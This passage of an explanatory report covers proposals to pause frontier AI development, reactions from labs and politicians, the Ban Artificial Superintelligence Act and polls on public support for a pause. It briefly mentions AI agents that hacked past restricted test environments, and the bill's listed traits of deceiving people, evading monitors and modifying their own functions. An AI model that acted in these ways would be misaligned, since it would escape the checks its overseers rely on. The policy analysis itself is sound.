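The second step has a legal problem because US antitrust law generally bars competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce, although a company may delay its own model. In June, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent a joint pause, an idea Anthropic had raised. Amodei therefore wants a waiver. According to The Indian Express, Altman replied that companies don't need a waiver to start building confidence in their safety. He is right about outside evaluators, whom each company can admit on its own, but a shared limit on the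 pace of development would require an agreement.

Amodei lists four levels of cooperation with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause, according to The New Indian Express. He opposes a pause, so he apparently regards the last level as remote. His model for a limit on recursive self-improvement is the American–Soviet arms limitation talks. The New Indian Express objects that nobody can measure a rate of self-improvement from a distance, whereas satellites could count missiles.

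Amodei also wants the United States to tighten export controls on chips while it slows down. The New Indian Express uses the game-theory model of Roussel and colleagues to argue that this is contradictory. If the leader pauses and the follower sprints, the follower stops only when it comes to fear a catastrophe more, and a chip shortage does not increase that fear. But a shortage can still slow the follower, which gives the leader more time.

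### Rivals agree and the president refuses

Altman agreed that companies need to pace frontier development and promised to admit independent evaluators too. Six weeks earlier, he said he had discussed the "need" to slow development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Musk wrote, "Dario is right," and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported a slower pace, but of the three, only Altman reportedly matched Amodei's commitment. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, backed independent auditors and wanted ways to make this "more than just talk", but insisted that a handful of companies must not control AI.

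According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns. He seemed to think a company can hold back when it has a reason to. Meta AI's own chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, had signed the July statement, which treats competitive pressure as the main obstacle to holding back.

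President Trump refused. Alberto reports that he said "whoever wins AI wins" and called the fear of AI a "hoax". Chinese state media were also hostile, with the *Global Times* describing Amodei's plan as an attempt to curb China's development through technological barriers.

Yet on 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Amodei says it calls for steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The accord is voluntary, no court can enforce it, and none of its measures limits how fast a company may develop AI. Trump could therefore sign it without changing his mind about slowing down.

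### Critics who want a stop

People who want to halt development object that the companies would keep racing under Amodei's plan. Common Dreams reports that Casar, who wants to outlaw superintelligence, answered Amodei's November essay by writing, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better." Amodei also wants laws and outlines one in his essay, so the disagreement is over what a law should forbid.

Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, makes a more detailed criticism. Amodei wants Anthropic near the front so that others will copy its safety practices, but competitors also copy its speed. Mowshowitz considers that a bad bargain if even the best company's practices are woefully inadequate. He notes that Amodei admits a company can influence others from second place. This is a strong point against racing for the lead, though a company far behind would probably have little influence.

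He also doubts that audits will be very effective. A developer could write a risk report that satisfies the law and reveals little. Anthropic wrote one framework for California's safety law and kept a separate policy for its own use. Anthropic has promised to stop if it cannot build AI safely, but Mowshowitz sees no explanation of why it would notice in time. Anthropic alone also decides whether to keep that promise, as it did with the pledge it dropped in February.

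### Critics who doubt the motives

Others suspect that the companies want rules for commercial reasons. Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express answers by citing the economist George Stigler, who argued some 50 years earlier that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it to their own benefit. A costly safety rule may hurt a large company much less than a small competitor.

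Amodei's proposals fit this suspicion only partly. His law would cover frontier companies and exempt smaller ones. He wants states to be able to pass stricter rules, and he opposes shielding companies from lawsuits for complying with a regulation. A company seeking protection would normally ask for the opposite. But a rule that blocks models that haven't had enough safety work could still favour Anthropic over xAI or Meta if Anthropic has more safety staff, and it could make it harder for a company just below the frontier to catch up.

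Critics also complain that warnings advertise the product, because an AI that might take over the internet sounds powerful enough to be worth buying. Alberto mentions people who read the September essay as a marketing ploy before Anthropic's stock market listing. The essay cost Anthropic little. Delaying a flagship model by six weeks costs more, so the delay is better evidence that Amodei means what he says. However, the delay began around the time of the listing, and investors may also value a reputation for caution.

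The political scientist Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine. But he argues that the head of the company that is winning the race, and that was telling investors about a $30 trillion market, should not decide how fast the race goes. By November Amodei agreed with much of this. He wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, and he wants compliance to be compulsory, as in aviation and medicine.

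### Can one company stop alone?

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped important work without a joint agreement, for periods from 11 days to at least six weeks, and neither collapsed. For short, partial pauses, this contradicts Axios's claim in July that no single laboratory could risk stopping alone. Anthropic had also lost sales of two models for several weeks under export controls, and it still completed a record-breaking Nasdaq listing in November. Its shares were up about 10 percent on the day Amodei announced the delay, though one day's trading proves little.

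These pauses were feasible partly because they were short. One researcher at a smaller developer estimates that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are roughly six months ahead of his institute's, and six weeks is about a quarter of that lead. The two leaders are probably much closer to each other, so either could lose its position by pausing for several months. Business Standard sees the same pressure in Anthropic's choice of 14 days, when the company's chief executive recommends at least 60.

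The companies also chose conditions they could meet. OpenAI restarted once it had fixed the weaknesses it had found in testing. Neither company has stopped all frontier training or promised to wait until researchers can show that a model's aims are safe, which could take years. Diario TI notes that Amodei presents Anthropic's current measures as experiments, so the company can drop them without breaking a promise.

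Anthropic has said it will extend its delay if it is not satisfied by January. If OpenAI releases a clearly stronger model before then, Anthropic will lose much more by extending the delay than it did by starting it.

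## The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

A law would spare Anthropic that choice, because every American competitor would have to stop as well. The most far-reaching bill before Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538). Its sponsors are Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and would pause work on the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had rules in place.

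### From announcement to introduction

Sanders and Casar introduced the bill on Wednesday 23 September 2026, and it still had no number that afternoon, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Some reports, such as MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, say that Sanders introduced it on 3 September, but he only announced it that day. The release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, calls it "forthcoming legislation".

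Sanders and Casar changed their definition of superintelligence in those three weeks. Their first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed banning any system able to "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. By 23 September, a system had to exceed human performance across most domains, according to the release that the Orlando Advocate reprinted.

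The first version might have banned OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which went on sale the same day. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI released the model on 3 September and that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence. That term usually means AI that is roughly as capable as people, so a ban on matching human performance could have covered Astra, but a ban on exceeding human performance in most domains is harder to apply to it.

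### What companies would have to stop

The bill also counts a system as superintelligence if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, regardless of how well it performs at other tasks. The bill would ban anyone from building or deploying either kind of system.

The pause covers systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), it would start at once and end when the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. In the meantime, no company could train a new model of that size. On any ordinary reading, a pause on development would also stop further training that made an existing large model stronger. A finished but unreleased model would presumably have to wait too, because nobody could yet give the approval the bill requires before public deployment.

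After the pause, a company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the department. The company would have to submit a plan before starting development and get final approval before release. The department would monitor models at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence it found.

People who break the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the bill calls the "corporate death penalty". Under it, MeriTalk says, a company would have to dissolve, lose its charter and permanently stop doing business.

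The condition for ending the pause gives the president a lot of power over its length. Staffing a new agency can take years. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, but it opened a year later and the Senate did not confirm its first director until July 2013. A president who disliked the new AI department could leave its posts empty, but that would prolong the pause he opposed. He could instead fill them quickly with people who would write weak rules and end the pause within months. Congress could reduce both problems by listing the rules that must exist before training resumes and dropping the staffing requirement.

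### Which models pass the limit

The limit of 10^25 operations was close to the frontier in 2023. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about twice that. Meta reported 3.8 × 10^25 for the largest Llama 3.1 model, which it released in 2024 for anyone to download. DeepSeek-V3 falls below the limit, at about 3 × 10^24.

Current flagship models far exceed the limit. If Astra took at least 100,000 chips and four to six months, as William Fithian estimates, and each chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, the total would be at least 4 to 6 × 10^26, or 40 to 60 times the limit. A company with 1,000 such chips, which would cost about $31 million at the draft treaty's prices, could reach the limit of 10^25 operations in about 290 days. The pause would therefore stop the leading laboratories and many smaller developers well behind them.

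The limit would still miss some capable models. MIRI's researchers cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, an ability that took 10^25 operations in late 2023 would now take about 4 × 10^23, so a company could train a model as strong as the early GPT-4 without coming near the limit. This matters little if the pause lasts a year, but the department would have to revise the limit if it kept using it after that.

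The European Union also uses a threshold of 10^25, but developers whose models pass it face extra duties and do not have to stop. An earlier Senate bill, S. 2938, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. CongressDocket, a bill tracker, notes that the bill would let the Secretary of Energy propose another definition for Congress to approve. The Sanders–Casar threshold would cover more companies than its sponsors suggest when they talk about the most advanced systems.

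### Recognising superintelligence

To apply the permanent ban, a regulator would have to decide which domains count, which people to compare the system with, and how to test it. Suppose the regulator tests a model in 20 domains, and the model beats the average adult in 16 of them and the average professional in 9. The model would count as superintelligent if the regulator compared it with the average adult, but it would be legal if the comparison were with the average professional. The regulator could also change the result by treating mathematics as one domain or dividing it into five.

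Regulators often turn vague standards into workable tests, and the department could publish a list of domains and passing scores. But the bill attaches prison sentences to the definition, and American courts can strike down a criminal law that doesn't tell people clearly enough what it forbids. Since 2024 the courts have also stopped deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws. The bill would be safer if Congress wrote the comparison into it or expressly let the department choose it.

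The second definition has a different weakness. Nobody can directly test whether a system could overthrow a government. Evaluators would have to rely on simulations and on tests of narrower abilities, such as hacking or evading monitors. As with any capability limit, the tests would usually come after training.

### What the precursor traits add

To deal with this, the bill would also ban systems that show signs of approaching superintelligence. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. One is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Others include hacking past restrictions, helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving people, and modifying its own functions. Nobody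 could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these traits, and companies could not use one in-house.

This part of the bill could matter more than the ban on superintelligence. Evaluators can test whether a model helps with weapons design much more easily, and years earlier, than they can test whether it exceeds people in most domains. Because the rule covers internal use, it would also apply to the unreleased models that companies use to build their next ones.

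But the list is very broad. Reason, a libertarian magazine, points out that the bill's sponsors say today's models can hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI". By the sponsors' own account, leading companies already have systems the bill would outlaw. The trait of deceiving people is even broader. A chatbot that can play a bluffing game or write a convincing phishing email has some capacity to deceive, so anyone who has downloaded such a model possesses a system with that trait. A court might well read the trait more narrowly because it appears in a list of signs of superintelligence, but few people would want to risk prison by relying on that reading.

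Reason notes that the penalties also apply to reckless violations. In American criminal law, recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Developers cannot reliably predict what a large model will be able to do, so a prosecutor could argue that starting almost any frontier training run is reckless. People who think such runs might kill everyone would consider that an advantage, but a company trying to comply would find it hard to know which runs were legal.

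The Act would also hinder safety work. The agents that found holes in OpenAI's restricted environments during its September pause have a trait it bans, the ability to hack past restrictions. A model that speeds up alignment research might also have a banned trait, because the same skills speed up AI research generally. A licence for defensive work would solve much of this problem, though companies would try to describe ordinary research as defensive.

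#### How much acceleration is too much?

Casar says he wants to stop AI from developing new AI "instead of humans". The trait listed in the bill is broader, since a model can greatly accelerate research while people remain in charge. According to Reason, the bill mentions recursive self-improvement once and does not define it.

The British AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November, uses the stricter meaning, in which no human takes part. People at AI companies still choose the priorities and judge the results, so no company would be breaking a ban that used this meaning. A company could also comply for a long time by having one person approve each step.

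Anthropic would probably already be in breach of the bill as worded. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, Anthropic reported that AI systems completed 26 percent of its research and development work with only high-level supervision in August, up from 1 percent five months earlier. Its safety policy treats progress as dramatically accelerated when capabilities improve twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Before its stock market listing in November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks Anthropic has already met it, based on the report from her colleagues at METR.

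Legislators could borrow that threshold to put a number on "greatly accelerate." But it measures a company's progress, while the bill bans a system. Two companies using identical models could progress at very different speeds because one had more chips or better researchers, so a regulator would have to decide whose results counted.

### The case for the bill

Sanders and Casar argue that a few executives should not decide whether to take risks with everyone's lives. Casar says that advanced AI is less regulated than the average food truck, and that no other industry is allowed to set safety rules according to its own tolerance for risk. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that when reporters asked Sanders whether he was being alarmist, he said he would rather be called an alarmist than a father or grandfather "asleep at the wheel".

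Some people who build AI support a ban. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, thinks superintelligence could turn out either very well or very badly, and says "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, thinks the current path will most likely lead to an existential catastrophe. Both statements appear in the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. These few named employees don't show how common such support is inside the companies. The 1,171 people who signed July's joint statement asked for much less than a ban.

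Sanders's office also quotes Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic as having promised to stop or pause if their technology outpaced their safeguards, and says that none has taken meaningful steps to keep that promise. That was too harsh even on 3 September, since the two companies had paused in August. Still, each company chose when to restart, which is the problem a law would help with most.

### The case against it

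President Trump opposes such a ban. "We will only encourage superintelligence," he told the United Nations General Assembly the day before Sanders and Casar introduced the bill. He wants the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake. Common Dreams concludes that he did not know "superintelligence" has a specific meaning in AI. If so, he was talking about AI in general and has not really answered the argument about systems beyond human control. His worry about losing to China is a more serious objection.

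Sanders argues that the United States and China could negotiate an agreement now, as Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev did on nuclear weapons. The bill would make it American policy to seek such agreements and use export controls to stop others from building superintelligence. But the domestic pause would begin without waiting for China. By one estimate, American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If the department took a year to open, as the financial bureau did, Chinese companies could catch up before American ones resumed.

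The sponsors could meet this objection by starting the pause only when China accepted a similar one, but they would then lose the chance to set an example and perhaps have to wait indefinitely. Casar acknowledges that some people, including some in the industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, has asked for a more modest agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards.

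Some people who fear superintelligence also have doubts about the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking the danger seriously but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary". He had earlier called for an enforceable deal between Trump and Xi Jinping.

### The votes in Congress

Neither chamber has voted on the bill. Bills that have not passed expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so Sanders and Casar will have to reintroduce theirs. They want Democrats to make it a top priority if the party controls both chambers. Representative Yassamin Ansari has also pressed Congress for a pause first, and then a ban on superintelligence.

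If every member votes, a bill needs 218 votes in the House. In the Senate it needs 51, or 50 plus the vice president's vote, but opponents can usually block it unless 60 senators agree to end debate. Budget bills can avoid that rule, but a criminal ban would not qualify as one. If the president vetoes the bill, supporters need two-thirds of each chamber to override the veto, or 290 representatives and 67 senators.

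Republicans hold 53 seats in the outgoing Senate, and Democrats hold 47, including two independents who caucus with them. Democrats would have needed to gain 13 seats in November's elections to have the 60 votes to end debate on their own, and 20 to override a veto. With a bare majority of 51, they would still need nine Republicans to end debate and 16 to override a veto by Trump. A House majority alone could hold hearings and pass the bill, which would put members on record, but it could not make the bill law.

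Some supporters are considering narrower measures because they need Republican votes. On 6 November, the day after METR published its findings on Anthropic, Casar wrote "Ban RSI", meaning recursive self-improvement. He then proposed a "skinny bill" on that subject alone for the new Congress and suggested that some Republicans might support it. The skinny bill would leave out the new department and the general pause, which are probably the hardest parts for Republicans to accept. It would still need the definition that the larger bill lacks.

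S. 2938, which Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, is less restrictive. It would require companies to put their most advanced systems through a government testing programme before deploying them, or pay at least $1 million a day, as Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* explains. In September, ten House members from both parties urged their leaders to speed up pending AI oversight bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

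The mandatory testing bill is the most likely of these to become law. It has sponsors in both parties and builds on an order Trump signed in June, which created a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release. He has not agreed to make that process compulsory, so he may have to change his mind, or Congress may have to attach the bill to legislation he is reluctant to veto, such as the annual defence bill.

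## What polls find when the question changes

Both sides of the argument over the Sanders–Casar bill can cite a poll. Soon after the sponsors announced it, the progressive polling firm Data for Progress surveyed more than 1,300 likely voters, and more than two-thirds agreed with the plan, Common Dreams reports. But in a June survey by the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, only 21 percent of likely voters preferred a temporary ban on more powerful AI to mandatory safety standards (*AI Toplines*, 2026).

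Other polls from 2026 fall in between. A poll for Politico by the London firm Public First found 48 percent in favour of a pause, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). In the September survey by Quinnipiac University Poll, 30 percent wanted companies to stop. The sample was 1,202 adults, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*. Support was lowest in the YouGov survey for CBS News, where very few people wanted to stop AI completely.

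| Pollster and sponsor | Dates in 2026 | Sample | What people could choose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov for CBS News | 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | Stop AI completely or slow it down | Very few for a complete stop |
| AI Policy Institute, for itself | 10–11 June | 1,007 likely voters | More powerful AI "would be made illegal for the time being", or mandatory safety measures | 21% ban, 66% safety measures |
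| Quinnipiac University Poll, for itself | 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | "Stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", slow down, or two other options | 30% stop, 47% slow down |
| Public First for Politico, in The Blaze | 13–15 September | 2,064 adults | Pause development to reduce risks, or continue it for more benefits | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| AI Policy Institute, for itself | 10–11 June | 1,007 likely voters | The same ban, or no regulation of AI systems | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
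| Data for Progress, in Common Dreams | Early September | Over 1,300 likely voters | Agree or disagree with the plan for a pause and a ban on superintelligence | More than two-thirds agree |

The AI Policy Institute found both 21 and 63 percent support for the same ban in the same survey by changing only the alternative offered, so most of this spread cannot come from people changing their minds over the summer.

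### One ban, two alternatives

The institute's ban is really a moratorium, since it would make it illegal to build AI systems more powerful than existing ones only until research had proved that they would be safe. Under the no-regulation option, developers would face no new rules and users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity. Under mandatory standards, developers would have to build in guardrails against extreme risks, such as AI that helps make biological weapons or evades human control.

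The institute asked voters to choose between two of these policies at a time. Pollsters call this a forced choice, although here voters could also say they were not sure.

| Choice | All voters | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards or no regulation | 78–8 | 82–7 | 77–9 | 74–8 |
| Ban or no regulation | 63–17 | 73–11 | 56–24 | 60–17 |
| Standards or ban | 66–21 | 64–26 | 69–18 | 66–19 |

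Voters who like the ban best should choose it over both no regulation and standards, so it can be the first choice of at most the 21 percent who preferred it to standards, plus some of the 13 percent who were unsure. If the same people answered both questions, at least 29 percent chose the ban over no regulation but standards over the ban, because the 63 percent who made the first choice and the 66 percent who made the second add up to 129 percent. These voters want something done about AI and would accept a ban if the only alternative were no regulation. The AI Policy Institute similarly interprets the 63 percent more as a refusal to leave AI unregulated than as a call for prohibition.

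The choice between standards and a ban was not quite fair, though. The institute writes that it presented regulation with the counterargument, but its question included no drawback of standards, such as cost or slower progress. The question also assumes that companies could build the guardrails if a law required them. A voter who knew that nobody can yet guarantee control of a very capable model might think only a ban could provide the safety that the standards are meant to provide. The institute could test this by telling half of its next sample about the problem and then giving everyone the same choice.

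### What agreement hides

In the same survey, 82 percent of voters agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it, and 8 percent disagreed. But if the same voters answered both questions, at least 48 percent must have agreed with this statement and also preferred safety standards to a ban. Those answers could be consistent, because the statement covers only AI smarter than humans, and some voters may think of safety standards as the way for a company to demonstrate control.

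People could also agree without giving anything up. For example, 86 percent wanted a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems, but the question did not say how one would work or what it would cost. Legislators can learn from such answers what voters hope for, but not which law they would choose.

Some people also tend to agree with any reasonable-sounding statement, out of politeness or to finish sooner. In the 1970s, the American survey researchers Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked people whether they agreed that individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime, and about 60 percent did. When the researchers gave a similar group the opposite statement, about 57 percent agreed.

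A forced choice avoids this problem because people have no single statement to agree with, and it shows which of two things they would give up. But the result depends heavily on which alternatives the pollster offers, so the 63 percent for a ban would have been badly misleading without the question that asked people to choose between a ban and standards.

### The autumn polls

Politico's question had no option to slow down. According to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, people could say that AI was good enough now and support a pause to reduce risks, or support continued development for significant benefits. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 47 percent chose to slow down. Quinnipiac's 30 percent for a pause would rise to Politico's 48 if about 18 of those 47 points, or roughly two in five of the people who want to slow down, moved to a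 pause when they had no middle option. This assumes the two samples held similar views.

The CBS respondents preferred a slowdown partly because they expected medical and scientific breakthroughs. The Los Angeles Times reports that in a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent about right and 8 percent too slow. People who think AI is developing too fast might want anything from mild regulation to a worldwide shutdown, so the 64 percent cannot be counted as support for a halt.

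The Data for Progress result is also hard to interpret because its question combined the bill's pause with its ban, so a voter who liked only one had to accept or reject both. The poll also offered no competing bill. Still, it shows that most voters do not find the plan absurd, which matters to a legislator who fears ridicule.

Poll results on extinction vary similarly. Quinnipiac found that 73 percent were concerned about human survival, and Politico found that 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, including 17 percent who thought it almost certain. An October Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults for ABC News and the Washington Post found that only 33 percent saw a high risk of extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

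These results are compatible, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent could be very concerned about it, call it a moderate risk and deny that it is a high one. Most people also may not be thinking mainly of AI that escapes human control. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52 percent said humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent said AI agents acting on their own. A halt to new training would do little to prevent the misuse of existing models.

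### Has the public become more worried?

Measuring a change in opinion requires asking the same question again. Pew Research Center (2026) has regularly asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023 and has stayed almost level since, at 51 percent in 2024, 50 percent in 2025 and 52 percent in June 2026. With a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points, the two-point rise since 2025 could be sampling error.

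Other repeated questions show some increase in concern. Fox News found that 56 percent of registered voters were concerned about AI in 2023, 63 percent in December 2025 and 66 percent in 2026. Research!America (2026) found that the share who thought AI's significant risks outweighed its potential to improve life rose from about 33 to 49 percent between 2020 and 2026. That question gave job loss, privacy and data abuse as examples of risks, so it is weak evidence of concern about extinction. Gallup (2026) found that trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31 to 27 percent in a year.

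Another Quinnipiac poll, reported in Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026), found that 55 percent of Americans in March 2026 expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from a year earlier. In September the figure was 53 percent. The Hugging Face attack and Jacob Coxon's resignation happened between March and September, but neither disrupted most people's daily lives, so the answers to this question may not reflect any effect they had on fear of losing control.

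In Quinnipiac's May 2023 poll, 54 percent of people said AI would threaten humanity and 31 percent said it would help, according to The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity* (2023). That result is not comparable with the September poll's 73 percent, because many people who are concerned that AI could threaten survival do not believe that it will.

#### The older polls on a pause

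After the open letter of March 2023, YouGov found between 58 and 61 percent support for pausing some kinds of AI development, depending on the wording. One version mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, then asked a similar question but referred only to "some" technology leaders, to put less pressure on people to agree. It found 51 percent support. The softer wording probably explains part of the drop, but the two surveys also used different samples.

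In a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute that year, 72 percent of voters wanted to slow AI down and 8 percent wanted to speed it up, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. In a second poll that September, 63 percent wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligence, according to Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?* A majority supported that kind of goal more than two years before Sanders and Casar wrote their bill.

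The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that by autumn 2025, just under two-thirds of 2,000 American adults supported an immediate pause until developers proved AI safe, and nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. More than a third of the sample must have supported both, so many people evidently did not see a pause and regulation as competing options.

Polls put support for a pause at about 60 percent in 2023, just under two-thirds in 2025 and 48 percent in 2026. These figures don't show whether support is growing or falling, because each pollster described the pause differently and offered different alternatives.

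### Who answers and who pays

The AI Policy Institute recruited its sample from opt-in panels, whose members volunteer to take online surveys, often for small rewards. It weighted the answers so that the sample resembled likely voters by age, gender, race, education and their vote in 2024. The reported margin of error, 4.2 points, is about what a simple random sample of 540 people would give, although 1,007 took part. The margin covers only random variation. If people who join survey panels feel differently about technology from others of the same age and education, weighting by those traits cannot correct for the difference.

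In 2023 the institute paid YouGov to repeat some of its questions and got similar results. This is reassuring about the institute's procedures, but less so about opt-in panels in general, because YouGov uses one too. The October poll for ABC is stronger in this respect because Ipsos chooses its panel members at random instead of accepting volunteers.

Careless answers are another problem on opt-in panels. Pew asked members of such a panel whether they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, and 12 percent of those under 30 said yes. The institute gave less weight to people who failed its attention checks, but some careless answers may have remained.

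A sponsor with a cause can affect a poll mainly by choosing its questions. Demand Progress, an advocacy group, asked in its *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) whether AI could be used dangerously in the next few years, giving weapons of mass destruction and blackmail as examples. Sixty-three percent said yes and 17 percent said no. The question named no benefits, and almost any powerful technology "could" be used dangerously, so the share who said yes is surprisingly low.

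Poll sponsors with no cause to promote also write lopsided questions. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) reports that in the 2025 Axios Harris poll, 77 percent said companies should get AI right even if this slowed progress, and 23 percent preferred rapid advances. This wording favors the first answer, since hardly anybody wants a company to get AI wrong. Readers can correct for this only if the pollster publishes the full wording, as the AI Policy Institute did.

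Many people may also form an opinion only when a pollster asks for it. In a survey in Cincinnati in the late 1970s, about a third of people gave an opinion on the "Public Affairs Act", a law that did not exist. Proposals to ban superintelligence do exist, but few people have thought about whether safety standards would work better than a ban. In Politico's poll, 22 percent said they did not know whether to pause. An opinion formed in a few seconds can still express real worry, but it could easily change if companies campaigned with warnings about lost jobs or China.

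### Party and China

When the AI Policy Institute asked about broad safety principles in June, Democrats and Republicans gave almost identical answers. For example, 84 percent of Democrats and 83 percent of Republicans agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans before they can control it. Matt Levendusky of the Annenberg Public Policy Center calls the lack of partisan polarization on AI particularly striking because Americans divide along party lines on almost everything else.

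But the parties differ more over whether AI is developing too fast and whether to pause it. In the AP-NORC poll, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, according to *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026). In Politico's poll, 58 percent of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 wanted a pause and 28 percent wanted development to continue. Trump's voters split almost evenly, with 44 percent supporting a pause and 40 percent opposing one, as the president does.

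The ABC poll found a similar difference over extinction, with 40 percent of Democrats and 24 percent of Republicans seeing a high risk of it. These gaps are wider than most of those in the June survey, and Trump had begun calling fears about AI a hoax in the meantime. He may have influenced his supporters, but the pollsters asked different questions, so nobody can tell from these results.

#### Does competition with China change minds?

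Supporters of a slowdown often cite polls in which voters put caution ahead of beating China. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that in December 2025, 8 in 10 voters favoured careful development to manage risks and 2 in 10 favoured rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. In 2024, three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach" over moving quickly, according to Tech Newsday's *US voters strongly prefer a cautious approach to AI*. In 2023, the AI Policy Institute presented five versions of the argument that America should build superintelligence before China, and a majority rejected each one, Vox reports.

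In a CBS poll, most people thought the United States needed AI to be competitive and had to develop it faster than China. This is compatible with the earlier results, because CBS asked about competition itself, while the earlier questions made people choose between competing with China and being careful. People can want AI to slow down and still want America to stay ahead, as long as the slowdown doesn't erase the American lead. A one-year pause probably would erase it, and many of them would then have to choose between the two.

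Politico's pollsters asked people to choose between keeping up with other countries on AI and putting safety first. Almost half of Trump's voters said the United States should not fall behind other countries, even if staying ahead meant taking risks. In Britain and Canada, 53 percent would accept falling behind for the sake of safety. People there have less to lose by falling behind, because neither country leads in AI development.

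People who worry about rivals do not always oppose regulation. In a June poll, 71 percent of American voters cared more about keeping powerful AI from enemies and preserving America's advantage than about developers' freedom to innovate, while 17 percent put that freedom first. A government could use this support to justify tighter security at AI companies, but not a pause that let China catch up.

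International agreements divide the parties more sharply. Fox News (2026) found in May that 6 in 10 Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries, while 6 in 10 Republicans wanted it to act independently. A month later, the AI Policy Institute asked about shared international safety standards and found that Republicans supported them by 49 to 33 percent. Republicans may have liked that proposal because it was more specific and because the question compared it with familiar agreements on aviation safety. A treaty that let Chinese inspectors into American data centres would probably get much less support, but neither poll described one.

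### Young and old

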